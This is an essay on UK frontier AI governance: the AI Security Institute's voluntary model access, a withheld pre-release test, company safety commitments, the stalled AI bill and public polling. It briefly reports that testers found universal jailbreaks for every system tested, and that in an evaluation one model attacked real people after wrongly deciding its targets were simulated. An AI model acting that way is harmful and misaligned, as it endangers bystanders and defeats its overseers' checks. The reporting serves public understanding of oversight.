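AISI depends on agreements with developers for access to their models. By April 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, acknowledged this dependence in February 2025, when he said AISI's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the companies (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

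The developer then decides how much to share. Testers can ask a chatbot dangerous questions with an ordinary subscription, but they learn more if they can also examine the filters around the model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave American and British government testers prototypes of its safeguards so that they could look for weaknesses before it deployed them. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that OpenAI reported a similar collaboration in October 2025 and that both were voluntary.

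AISI concentrates on serious security risks. When Kyle renamed it in February 2025, his department said the institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech (DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). It also studies the loss of human control over AI.

In April 2026, for example, AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The network had no active defenders, and AISI warned that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended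 one.

Other tests check a model's safeguards by searching for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round its safety rules. The time testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, but they could still bypass the protections of every system they tested (DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

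AISI publishes some of its findings quickly. The Mythos results came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, and AISI was the only government body outside the United States that had been able to test it, The Star reports. Liz Kendall, the minister responsible for AISI at the time, used the results in an open letter urging business leaders to improve their defences (Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*). AISI can also test open-weight models without asking permission, and it found that two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were only four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills.

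But the public cannot easily find out which models AISI has not tested. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). MPs have also had trouble questioning AISI. Byrne (2026) complained to its director on 7 September that the business committee had asked for a meeting in July and had received no definite reply in almost two months.

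AISI's published work doesn't suggest that it goes easy on the companies whose goodwill it needs. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often convinced itself, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The investigation found similar problems in other companies' models. AISI published it in October, when it still relied on Anthropic for access.

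AISI can publish its objections to a model and brief ministers about them, but it cannot stop a release. A peer said in a Lords debate in June 2026 that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the models anyway (Westminster Brief). These two models were not unusual in this, because AISI has found ways round the safeguards of every system it has tested. A rule against releasing any model with a known weakness would therefore forbid all of them. At present, the developer decides which weaknesses are serious enough to delay a launch.

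OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told MPs in October that if AISI or the intelligence agencies warned of a danger, his company would treat the warning as a top priority and could halt the training or deployment of a model it controlled. Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith told them that his company would withdraw a model if it saw convincing evidence of danger. On these terms, the developer decides whether the evidence is convincing. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, which reports both statements, adds that the companies cannot always switch off a model that another firm hosts.

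Ministers have so far declined to give AISI more authority. When Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, was asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, she replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In April 2026 Narayan described AISI's role as building "an evidence base" of the risks (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (2026)). A decent argument for leaving AISI as it is is that engineers will probably show an unfinished safeguard more readily to a scientist than to an inspector who can fine them. The business committee takes account of this by proposing a separate regulator.

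### Mythos 5.1 and the missing test

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, its most advanced model for cyber security and biology, to a limited group of approved partners. About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not tested the model before release, although comparable American organisations had. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic controlled who could use the model, so AISI could not test it after release as it can a public chatbot.

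AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to Byrne that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI was in daily contact with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

Anthropic declined to comment on the Financial Times report. It had said earlier that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as soon as possible, which was the closest it came to an explanation (Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*). Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked the company to hold the model back, but nobody confirmed this.

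The suspicion was at least plausible. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that in June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most capable models, and that the company suspended access for every customer to avoid breaking the order. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. An American official called this standing policy for every new frontier model, ITPro reports. If so, Anthropic may have had little choice over Mythos 5.1.

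Anthropic faced no penalty. It is unclear whether it broke a promise, because de Zoete referred only to "long-standing arrangements" for testing and did not say they covered every model. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help reduce them. The Cabinet Office pointed to AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*).

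The government responded by negotiating. The talks that Narayan mentioned to Parliament lasted several weeks and included a royal gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). When he announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models, he named only Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether AISI received Mythos 5.1. He also admitted that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

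### How well companies keep their commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contained one of the industry's best-known promises, to pause the development of more powerful models if the company's safety measures had not kept up. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, just over six months before the Mythos 5.1 release, and removed that unilateral commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

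Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, which could leave everyone less safe. That may well be true, but the same objection applies to any single company's promise of restraint, including the one each signatory made in Seoul. It is debatable whether the new policy is consistent with Anthropic's own Seoul commitment, and no one has the authority to decide.

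Companies have also held back models when no law required it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, Duff Gordon told MPs, the model "didn't refuse enough" (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, WSOC-TV reports. These decisions cost money, so they are evidence that some developers take safety seriously, though they are weaker evidence of what a company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

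The most systematic evidence concerns a different set of promises, which 16 companies made to the White House from July 2023 onwards. Researchers scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average was 53%, so outsiders can't check about half of what the companies promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises, since it may have good reasons not to describe its security in public.

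Confidentiality also limits what Parliament can check. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. When Byrne asked for the unredacted report, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused, saying that the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. Anthropic did not have to let METR in, but a committee of MPs still had to rely on a version that the company had redacted.

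Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues that a voluntary testing body gives developers a commercial reason to be careful, because customers can see which systems are insecure. This incentive works best when businesses can choose between models, and less well for dangers to people who never bought the product. RAND notes that competition between developers raises doubts about self-regulation, but also that very strict security rules could keep small firms out of the market.

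### Displacement or preparation

Voluntary schemes might make a binding law less likely by making it seem unnecessary and by giving the government access it is afraid to lose. This can be called the displacement hypothesis. The preparation hypothesis is that these schemes make a good law more likely, because officials learn how to test models and Parliament can later adopt the standards they develop.

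Both hypotheses predict a period when a government has a well-funded institute, praises it and has no law, so Britain in 2024 fits both. How ministers respond when a voluntary arrangement fails, and whether their bills reuse its content, would be better evidence. Internal papers showing that ministers shelved a bill to protect AISI's access would be strong evidence of displacement, but no such papers are known.

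The loss of access in September was a good test of whether voluntary arrangements were displacing law, and the government's response suggests that they were. Ministers negotiated to restore access but did not propose a legal right to it. In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to look at stronger rules in the cyber bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The next day, according to Byrne, senior officials admitted to his committee that the government had not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee). However, if Washington had told Anthropic to withhold the model, a British statute might not have secured access either, and ministers could reasonably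 have thought that diplomacy would work faster.

Ministers use AISI to reassure people who want more regulation. In February 2026, Narayan put AISI first in his list of the "building blocks of trust" in AI (UK Parliament). In the Lords in June, a minister answered concerns about Mythos 5 and Fable 5 partly by pointing out that AISI had been able to test both (Westminster Brief).

There is less evidence that fear of losing access held back a law. British officials worried about it, and the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risk in the summer of 2026, Minval Politika reports, but Britain had already gone years without a law by then. The fear cannot explain the lack of a law in Canada or Australia, because neither government had comparable access to protect. Canada's testing institute was about two months old when its proposed AI act died, and Australia had no such institute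 when it proposed its mandatory guardrails.

The drafting history supports the view that voluntary commitments were preparation for law. The Tony Blair Institute cites media reports that the bill the Starmer government was then planning would have made companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turned AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. Canada designed its voluntary code as a bridge to its act, and Australia wrote its voluntary and mandatory guardrails together. In all three countries, officials used voluntary rules as a draft for binding ones, but the binding rules were not passed. Some other jurisdictions have since turned company safety frameworks into legal duties, so voluntary commitments evidently don't prevent legislation in general.

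AISI's work has also strengthened the case for legislation. Burnham drew on its advice that AI might outrun human control when he warned MPs on 30 November, and the institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street.

The voluntary schemes seem to have made it easier for British ministers to put off a law, but they don't seem to be the main reason there isn't one. The schemes did much of the preparation their supporters hoped for, but testers and civil servants cannot introduce a bill. If the next King's Speech includes a bill that gives a regulator the access AISI now has to negotiate, the case that the schemes were preparing for a law will look much stronger. If another model is withheld and the response is another round of talks, that would be hard to explain as preparation.

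## Government control of parliamentary time and Britain's promised AI bill

Sir Keir Starmer's Labour government promised a law on frontier AI in July 2024, when it had a Commons majority of more than 150 seats. Starmer left office two years later without introducing one, although no opposition party could have stopped him. A British government with a majority that large can pass almost any bill it wants and keep almost any other from reaching a vote.

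### Agenda control and veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Each veto player has a set of possible laws it prefers to the existing one. A new law can pass only if it belongs to all of these sets, and Tsebelis calls this overlap the winset. An extra veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it. He therefore expects laws to change less often in countries with many veto players, especially if those players want very different things.

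Very few actors in Britain can veto a bill. The House of Lords can delay most bills but not block them, and by convention it does not vote down a bill that the governing party promised in its manifesto. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. A government with a secure majority is therefore close to being the only veto player, and it can pass anything it prefers to the existing law. If it prefers the existing law to every alternative, no new law passes.

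A majority of MPs could in theory vote for a law that ministers oppose, but the government's control of the agenda usually prevents the vote. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), a study of the US House of Representatives, Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins distinguish the positive power to bring a proposal to a vote from the negative power to keep it from one. British governments have a great deal of both, because the Commons' rules put government business first at every sitting, with a few listed exceptions. Herbert Döring compared 18 West European parliaments in 1995 and found that the government alone set the chamber's timetable only in Britain and Ireland.

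The National Security (State Threats) Bill, which dealt with hostile states, shows how quickly a government that controls parliamentary time can move legislation. On 17 June 2026 ministers asked the Commons to take the bill through every stage in one afternoon. An Opposition speaker who supported the bill complained that ministers had given notice only late the day before, and that "the months of debate that the Bill should have had are gone", according to Westminster Brief's *National Security (State Threats) Bill (Allocation of Time)* (2026). The bill was law by 19 August, according to UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026). A shortage of debating time therefore does not always stop a bill, but this one had the Opposition's support and a finished text, whereas the text of the AI bill was never published.

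Veto player theory explains less about what happens before a bill reaches Parliament, because it usually treats a single-party cabinet as one actor. In practice, a minister needs the agreement of colleagues whose departments the bill affects, and then has to persuade a cabinet committee to include it in the session's programme. The Treasury or the business department can hold up a bill at this stage even if it would pass the Commons easily. The disagreement over the scope of AI rules that Breese described in October was this kind of dispute within government.

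### The narrow bill of 2024 and its delays

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) also notes this more cautious tone. The government published a list of about 40 planned bills with the speech, but it did not include an AI bill.

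Ministers had in mind a short bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to let the AI Security Institute test those models before release. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he expected to legislate within the next year. The bill would have been about as easy to pass as any technology bill, since it would have affected only a few companies and required little that they had not already offered to do.

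The Guardian reported in February 2025 that the bill, which Labour sources had expected before Christmas, would not appear until at least the summer. Its sources attributed the delay mainly to the government's wish to align with the new administration in Washington. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" AI bill covering copyright as well as safety, and planned to introduce it in the next parliamentary session.

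Starmer moved Kyle to another department in September 2025 and gave the technology brief to Liz Kendall. Two months later, a peer asked which powers over superintelligent AI the government was considering for its legislation. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, acknowledged that the possibility of such systems "must be taken seriously" and said that AI was already regulated in the UK, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (2025). The manifesto had promised new rules because ministers thought existing ones did not cover the most powerful models.

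The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, included bills on cyber security, health data, digital identity and facial recognition, and Jones called the lack of an AI bill conspicuous. Starmer was by then fighting to keep his job, and he left office before the end of July. Work on the AI bill seems to have lapsed during his last months as prime minister, since ministers published no draft and stopped giving dates for one.

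### How copyright became part of the AI bill

Issue linkage, an idea from the study of international negotiations, means joining separate disputes so that people have to settle them together, in this case in a single bill. James Sebenius explained in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding an issue can make a deal possible, because each side can give way on whatever it cares about less. It can also prevent a deal by bringing in new parties who would rather have no agreement than a bad one.

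AI developers train their models on vast numbers of books, songs and pictures, often without the rights holders' permission. In December 2024 the government proposed to allow this unless the rights holders opted out. Musicians, authors and publishers were furious, and the consultation received more than 11,500 responses. The dispute is about who gets paid for creative work and has almost nothing to do with whether a model could help someone attack the power grid, but both issues involve the same companies.

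Critics of the government used the Data (Use and Access) Bill to seek a binding rule for AI developers. The bill covered matters such as digital identity checks, electronic registers of births and deaths, and a map of underground pipes and cables. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer and film director, proposed an amendment that would have required AI developers to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords passed it by 272 votes to 125 on 12 May 2025, and the Commons rejected it by 297 votes to 168 two days later. The Lords sent back new versions on 19 May, 2 June and 4 June, and the government used its majority to reject each one. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that AI and copyright dominated this "ping-pong", the exchange of a disputed bill between the two Houses.

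The peers gave way in mid-June, and the bill became law on the 19th. In return, ministers accepted a legal duty to report on copyright and AI within nine months. The government had won every vote in the Commons, but the argument took up a month of ministers' time and turned many well-known artists against them.

After this, ministers had a defensible reason to include copyright in the AI bill. Peers had attached the issue to the data bill even though that bill was not about AI training. They would almost certainly have tried the same with a short bill on frontier safety, which was much closer to the subject. If ministers had to argue about copyright anyway, it made some sense to argue over their own proposals. A government source told the Guardian that the AI bill might be a way to find a solution.

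Linking the two issues made the bill much harder to agree, though. The narrow bill had needed a few developers to accept it, and most of them had already promised to cooperate. Ministers could not introduce the wider bill, including its rules on testing for dangerous capabilities, until they had a copyright policy that both the creative industries and the AI companies could tolerate, and they had just spent six months failing to find one. A publisher with no view on safety testing had a reason to fight the bill if its copyright terms were poor, and a developer willing to have its models tested might oppose the bill over the cost of training data.

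This changed the government's own preferences. Ministers could have preferred a narrow safety bill to the existing law and still preferred the existing law to any combined bill they could think of. None of this added a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, because songwriters and software companies do not vote in Parliament.

There is no public evidence that ministers added copyright to the AI bill in order to bury it, a tactic some people suspect governments of using. The data bill is enough to explain why ministers thought they had to deal with copyright. But the government could have introduced the narrow bill and removed any copyright amendments in the Commons, as it had just done four times. This would have meant more bad headlines and perhaps another month of ping-pong between the Houses.

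### Burnham's reorganisation of technology policy

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and, in his first week, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for the AI bill. Rishi Sunak had created the department less than three and a half years earlier. The new government argued that technology matters to every part of the economy and should not have its own department. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) found that experts were divided. The old department had built up expertise, but one former think tank director pointed to its low morale, "perpetual restructuring" and slow progress in important areas.

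Several departments now share responsibility for AI policy. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) describes a letter from three ministers that finally set out who does what in September. The prime minister's office took over the AI Security Institute. The business department is responsible for AI growth, investment and infrastructure, and the culture department for cyber security. Narayan, the AI minister, works for both the prime minister's office and the business department. A taskforce under Lord Vallance is in charge of overall strategy.

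A bill that gave the institute's testing a legal basis would probably need the agreement of all three departments. One is responsible for the testers, another for attracting investment from the companies they test, and the third for the cyber bill, the only current legislation that covers AI agents. Previously, a single secretary of state was responsible for all three areas. Policy would still have needed cabinet approval, but one minister could have settled the main arguments first.

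Moving the work also took time. One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball in July that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. When the ministers' letter came out on 11 September, some policy areas still had no department and some staff did not know where they would be working. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's decision to release Mythos 5.1 without a British test both happened during this period, so the government had to respond while still deciding who was responsible for what.

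Burnham's initial priorities were the cost of living, social care and devolving power to the regions. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the Financial Times described AI as "largely peripheral" for him when he took office, but said he had since promised to take personal charge of defending the country against its dangers. A cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the AI Security Institute's letter about AI building AI seem to have changed his mind. By 30 November, when he spoke to senior MPs, he accepted that Britain's existing approach might not always be enough as the technology developed, Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported.

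However, he did not promise an AI bill. When MPs asked about one, he indicated that countries should agree common principles before Britain passed more laws of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to reach that agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. He conceded that governments might have to start applying safeguards before then, and that the cyber bill does not fully deal with the problem. Ten days earlier, the government had replied to the human rights committee's call for an AI bill by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators. The government has given no timetable for a bill.

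If ministers wait for the summit, they will have less than two years to write and pass a bill before the next general election, due by August 2029. That is enough time for a short bill, but may not be enough for one that also has to settle copyright.

Other measures have moved faster because they don't need a new Act. Burnham has set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. According to 10 Downing Street, the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use it and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The committee could also affect legislation, because the prime minister can use it to overrule the three departments if they disagree about a bill. Such disagreement will then be a less convincing reason for not having one.

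### What other legislators have tried

Any MP or peer can introduce a bill, but most struggle to get it debated. The Commons normally sets aside 13 Fridays in each session for private members' bills. Twenty MPs chosen by ballot get priority on those days, and other members' bills come after theirs. According to Parallel Parliament, often only the ballot bills get a chance to progress.

In the unusually good 2022–23 session, 24 private members' bills became law out of well over a hundred introduced, a success rate of less than one in four. A bill on frontier AI would face worse odds, because many of the bills that succeed are short, uncontroversial measures that government departments write and hand to a willing backbencher. Nearly all have ministers' support, and a private member's bill that the government opposes has a close to zero chance of becoming law. In the Lords, too, private members'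 bills that succeed tend to be on "technical, non-partisan matters", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025).

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has tried more than once to get an AI bill through Parliament. In November 2023 he introduced a bill that would have created an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them. At its second reading he told the Lords that it was "time to legislate and to lead" (Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024)). The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but Sunak called an election that month and the bill lapsed before MPs could debate it. This is the furthest any general AI bill has got in the UK Parliament.

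Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists a first reading that day and no later stage, so the bill died when the session ended in 2026. On 4 June 2026 he opened a Lords debate on whether there was a case for an AI bill covering all sectors. He criticised the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary and so-called domain-specific approach" and described young people being rejected for jobs by AI without knowing it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). Such a debate requires a minister to defend the policy but does not change the law.

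Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, went further with his Artificial Superintelligence Bill. He introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill, which would make it a crime to develop AI capable of escaping human authority and seriously damaging national security. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, offenders could face large fines or prison, and ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were still "exploring" narrower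 national security measures.

The second reading was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed Sobel's bill twelfth of 28, behind bills on housing, cancer and gambling. Thirteen of the 28 belonged to one MP, the Conservative member for Christchurch. The Commons sits for about five hours on a Friday and rarely finishes more than two or three contested bills. There seem to be no press reports of a debate on Sobel's bill that day, so MPs very probably never reached it.

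When time runs out on a Friday, the clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can block any of them by shouting "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025) shows one bill after another being blocked this way. The Climate and Nature Bill was put off for more than ten months, until the end of May 2026. The Bank of England (Inflation Targets) Bill was also blocked, and a bill with the same title was on the list for 13 November 2026, two places above Sobel's. An objecting MP does not have to give a reason, and the government's whips often object themselves.

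Amendments are a better route for a backbencher, because the bill they attach to already has government time. Sobel proposed one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have given ministers a "kill switch", a power to shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency. It did not get into the bill in the Commons, and in July he wrote in PoliticsHome that he hoped the Lords would take it up in the autumn. ControlAI supported this proposal as well. The amendment would have put a definition of superintelligence into British law, possibly the first anywhere, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

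Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea. He described his amendment as a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could damage essential services, and said ministers would use the power only as a last resort (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected a kill switch, but in October it put forward its own clause on AI. Sobel and Clement-Jones may deserve some of the credit, though well-publicised break-ins by AI agents that summer would have put pressure on ministers anyway. A British kill switch would also need other countries' cooperation to be effective (Mondaq), so the government had another reason to reject it.

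The Lords is a better place than the Commons to press amendments because the government has no majority there. Peers can force ministers to negotiate, but their leverage is limited. In the copyright dispute, Kidron won four Lords votes in about three weeks and secured only the promise of a report.

Select committees cannot introduce bills. The government normally replies to their reports within two months, so the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee can expect a response on the ten gaps it identified in January 2027. Judging by the human rights committee's experience, that response may well not propose a bill.

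### Lack of time, lack of staff or ministers' choice

A shortage of debating time explains little of the delay. The session that began in July 2024 lasted about 22 months, nearly twice as long as usual. In that time the technology department got its data bill through both Houses and began taking its cyber bill through Parliament. A bill of a few clauses on testing frontier models would have needed a small part of the time ministers spent on either.

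Staffing is a better explanation for the delay in the first half of 2025. The officials who knew most about AI and copyright were busy with the data bill until June, and the Guardian's government source said that work on a copyright settlement would begin properly once that bill had passed. This explains some of the delay to the wider AI bill, but does little to explain what had happened to the narrow one, which had no copyright provisions and which Labour sources had expected before Christmas.

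From June 2025 until May 2026, ministers had a harder problem, because nobody had an acceptable answer on copyright and this prevented agreement on a text. But the dispute delayed the safety measures only because ministers had chosen to combine the two issues, which they could have separated again at any time. Ministers also chose to leave an AI bill out of the 2026 King's Speech, even if Starmer was too weak by then to want another fight. The programme had room for digital identity, a scheme that Burnham abandoned two months later. That presumably freed some time in the new session, but no AI bill has filled it.

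The reorganisation caused a shortage of working staff from July until at least the middle of September 2026. A new prime minister with other priorities can reasonably ask for a few months. But Burnham chose to break up the department, and he could easily have kept a small team together for a bill he wanted quickly. Since 30 November the explanation has been simpler, because he has said he is waiting for the G20. He may be right that rules agreed by the G20 would achieve more than rules that apply only in Britain, and people can at least check in a year's time whether his condition has been met.

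On the evidence so far, shortages of time and staff probably delayed Britain's AI bill by several months, while ministers' choices account for most of the remaining delay. Lack of time would look much more important if papers showed that a finished bill had been set aside to make room for other legislation, but no such papers have appeared.

Those choices were decisive because the government controls the parliamentary agenda. If backbenchers could easily bring their own bills to a vote, Holmes or Sobel might at least have found out whether a majority agreed with them. But agenda control does not explain why two prime ministers with large majorities put other things first. Governments regularly find time for measures that they expect voters to reward them for passing or punish them for neglecting, and for most of this period ministers had little reason to think a frontier AI bill was one of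 them.

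## Public concern and why it has not become a government priority

Most people in Britain tell pollsters that AI worries them and that they want more rules for it, but very few name it among the country's most important problems. Someone can believe that AI is dangerous and want the government to regulate it, but still vote based on hospital waiting times. Campaigners usually quote the figures on danger and regulation, while a government deciding what to put in a King's Speech has more reason to look at salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with others.

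### How dangerous people think AI is

YouGov polled 1,287 UK adults in December 2025 and found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) surveyed 3,510 adults and found that 38% thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 25% in August 2024. Another 13% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal.

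Between 55% and 65% of respondents in each of six countries, including Britain and Canada, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each country for Politico on 13–15 September 2026.

Measured concern about AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and only 17% chose AI, against 55% for nuclear war (YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial*). When Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) asked people to list three causes without prompting, an estimated 9% of adults mentioned AI. People asked about AI alone can agree that it is worrying without comparing it with anything else.

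Poll answers about what might cause human extinction also change with the news. YouGov found that the share of Britons who chose nuclear war rose from 43% to 61% after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The share who chose AI rose from 7% to 17% between February 2022 and the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was new and prominent researchers were warning about extinction.

### What support for regulation is worth

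In September 2026 the polling company Opinium found that 69% of UK adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. On the most powerful systems, 37% wanted development paused until there were stronger safeguards, and 18% wanted it stopped altogether.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Of those surveyed, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. In a later Ada Lovelace Institute poll, 89% supported an independent regulator. Lord Holmes cites that figure in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, where he argues for an AI bill similar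 to his own.

Canadians and Australians give similar answers. Public First asked people to choose between pausing the development of more powerful AI and continuing it for its benefits. About half chose a pause in Britain (50.8%) and Canada (50.2%), if the national figures in 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* are for that question. The article presents them as measures of perceived risk, but they match the range that Irtafax gives for a pause. In Australia, Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and Jessica Graham surveyed 1,141 adults in early 2024 for *Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. About nine in ten supported a new government body to regulate AI, and eight in ten agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority.

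But people can tell a pollster they want more regulation without considering what they might lose. Opinium's question did not mention higher prices, lost investment or less useful chatbots. Researchers at King's College London did include a trade-off in April 2026, and two-thirds of the public still said that AI companies should be closely regulated even if that slowed development (ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*). *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) gives the sample as 2,000 people aged 16 and over. The King's result is better evidence than Opinium's, but 48% of the same people said they would rather avoid AI-based technology, so many of them would not lose anything they wanted if development slowed.

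People's use of AI is also hard to reconcile with their stated views. In a YouGov poll reported in June 2026, 42% of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could (TechRadar's *Nearly half of us wish we could just click our fingers*). By October, about half of Britons were using AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. People can sincerely wish nobody had a technology and still use it, but their use suggests that a law taking it away could lose support quickly.

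"More regulation" also covers very different laws. When the ONS asked people how AI could harm their own lives, 81% chose difficulty telling whether news is fake and 77% chose the use of their data without consent. Opinium's 69% would include both someone who wants a law against deepfakes and someone who wants inspectors inside OpenAI. The polls are therefore weak evidence of support for any particular bill, but much better evidence that public opposition did not stop the British government, because hardly anyone wants less regulation.

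### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Every month the polling company Ipsos asks about 1,000 British adults to name the most important issues facing the country, without giving them a list to choose from. In Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2026* (2026), 43% named immigration, 30% the economy, and 22% each the National Health Service (NHS) and inflation. AI was not among the top answers, which included subjects that only 11% named, such as education and crime.

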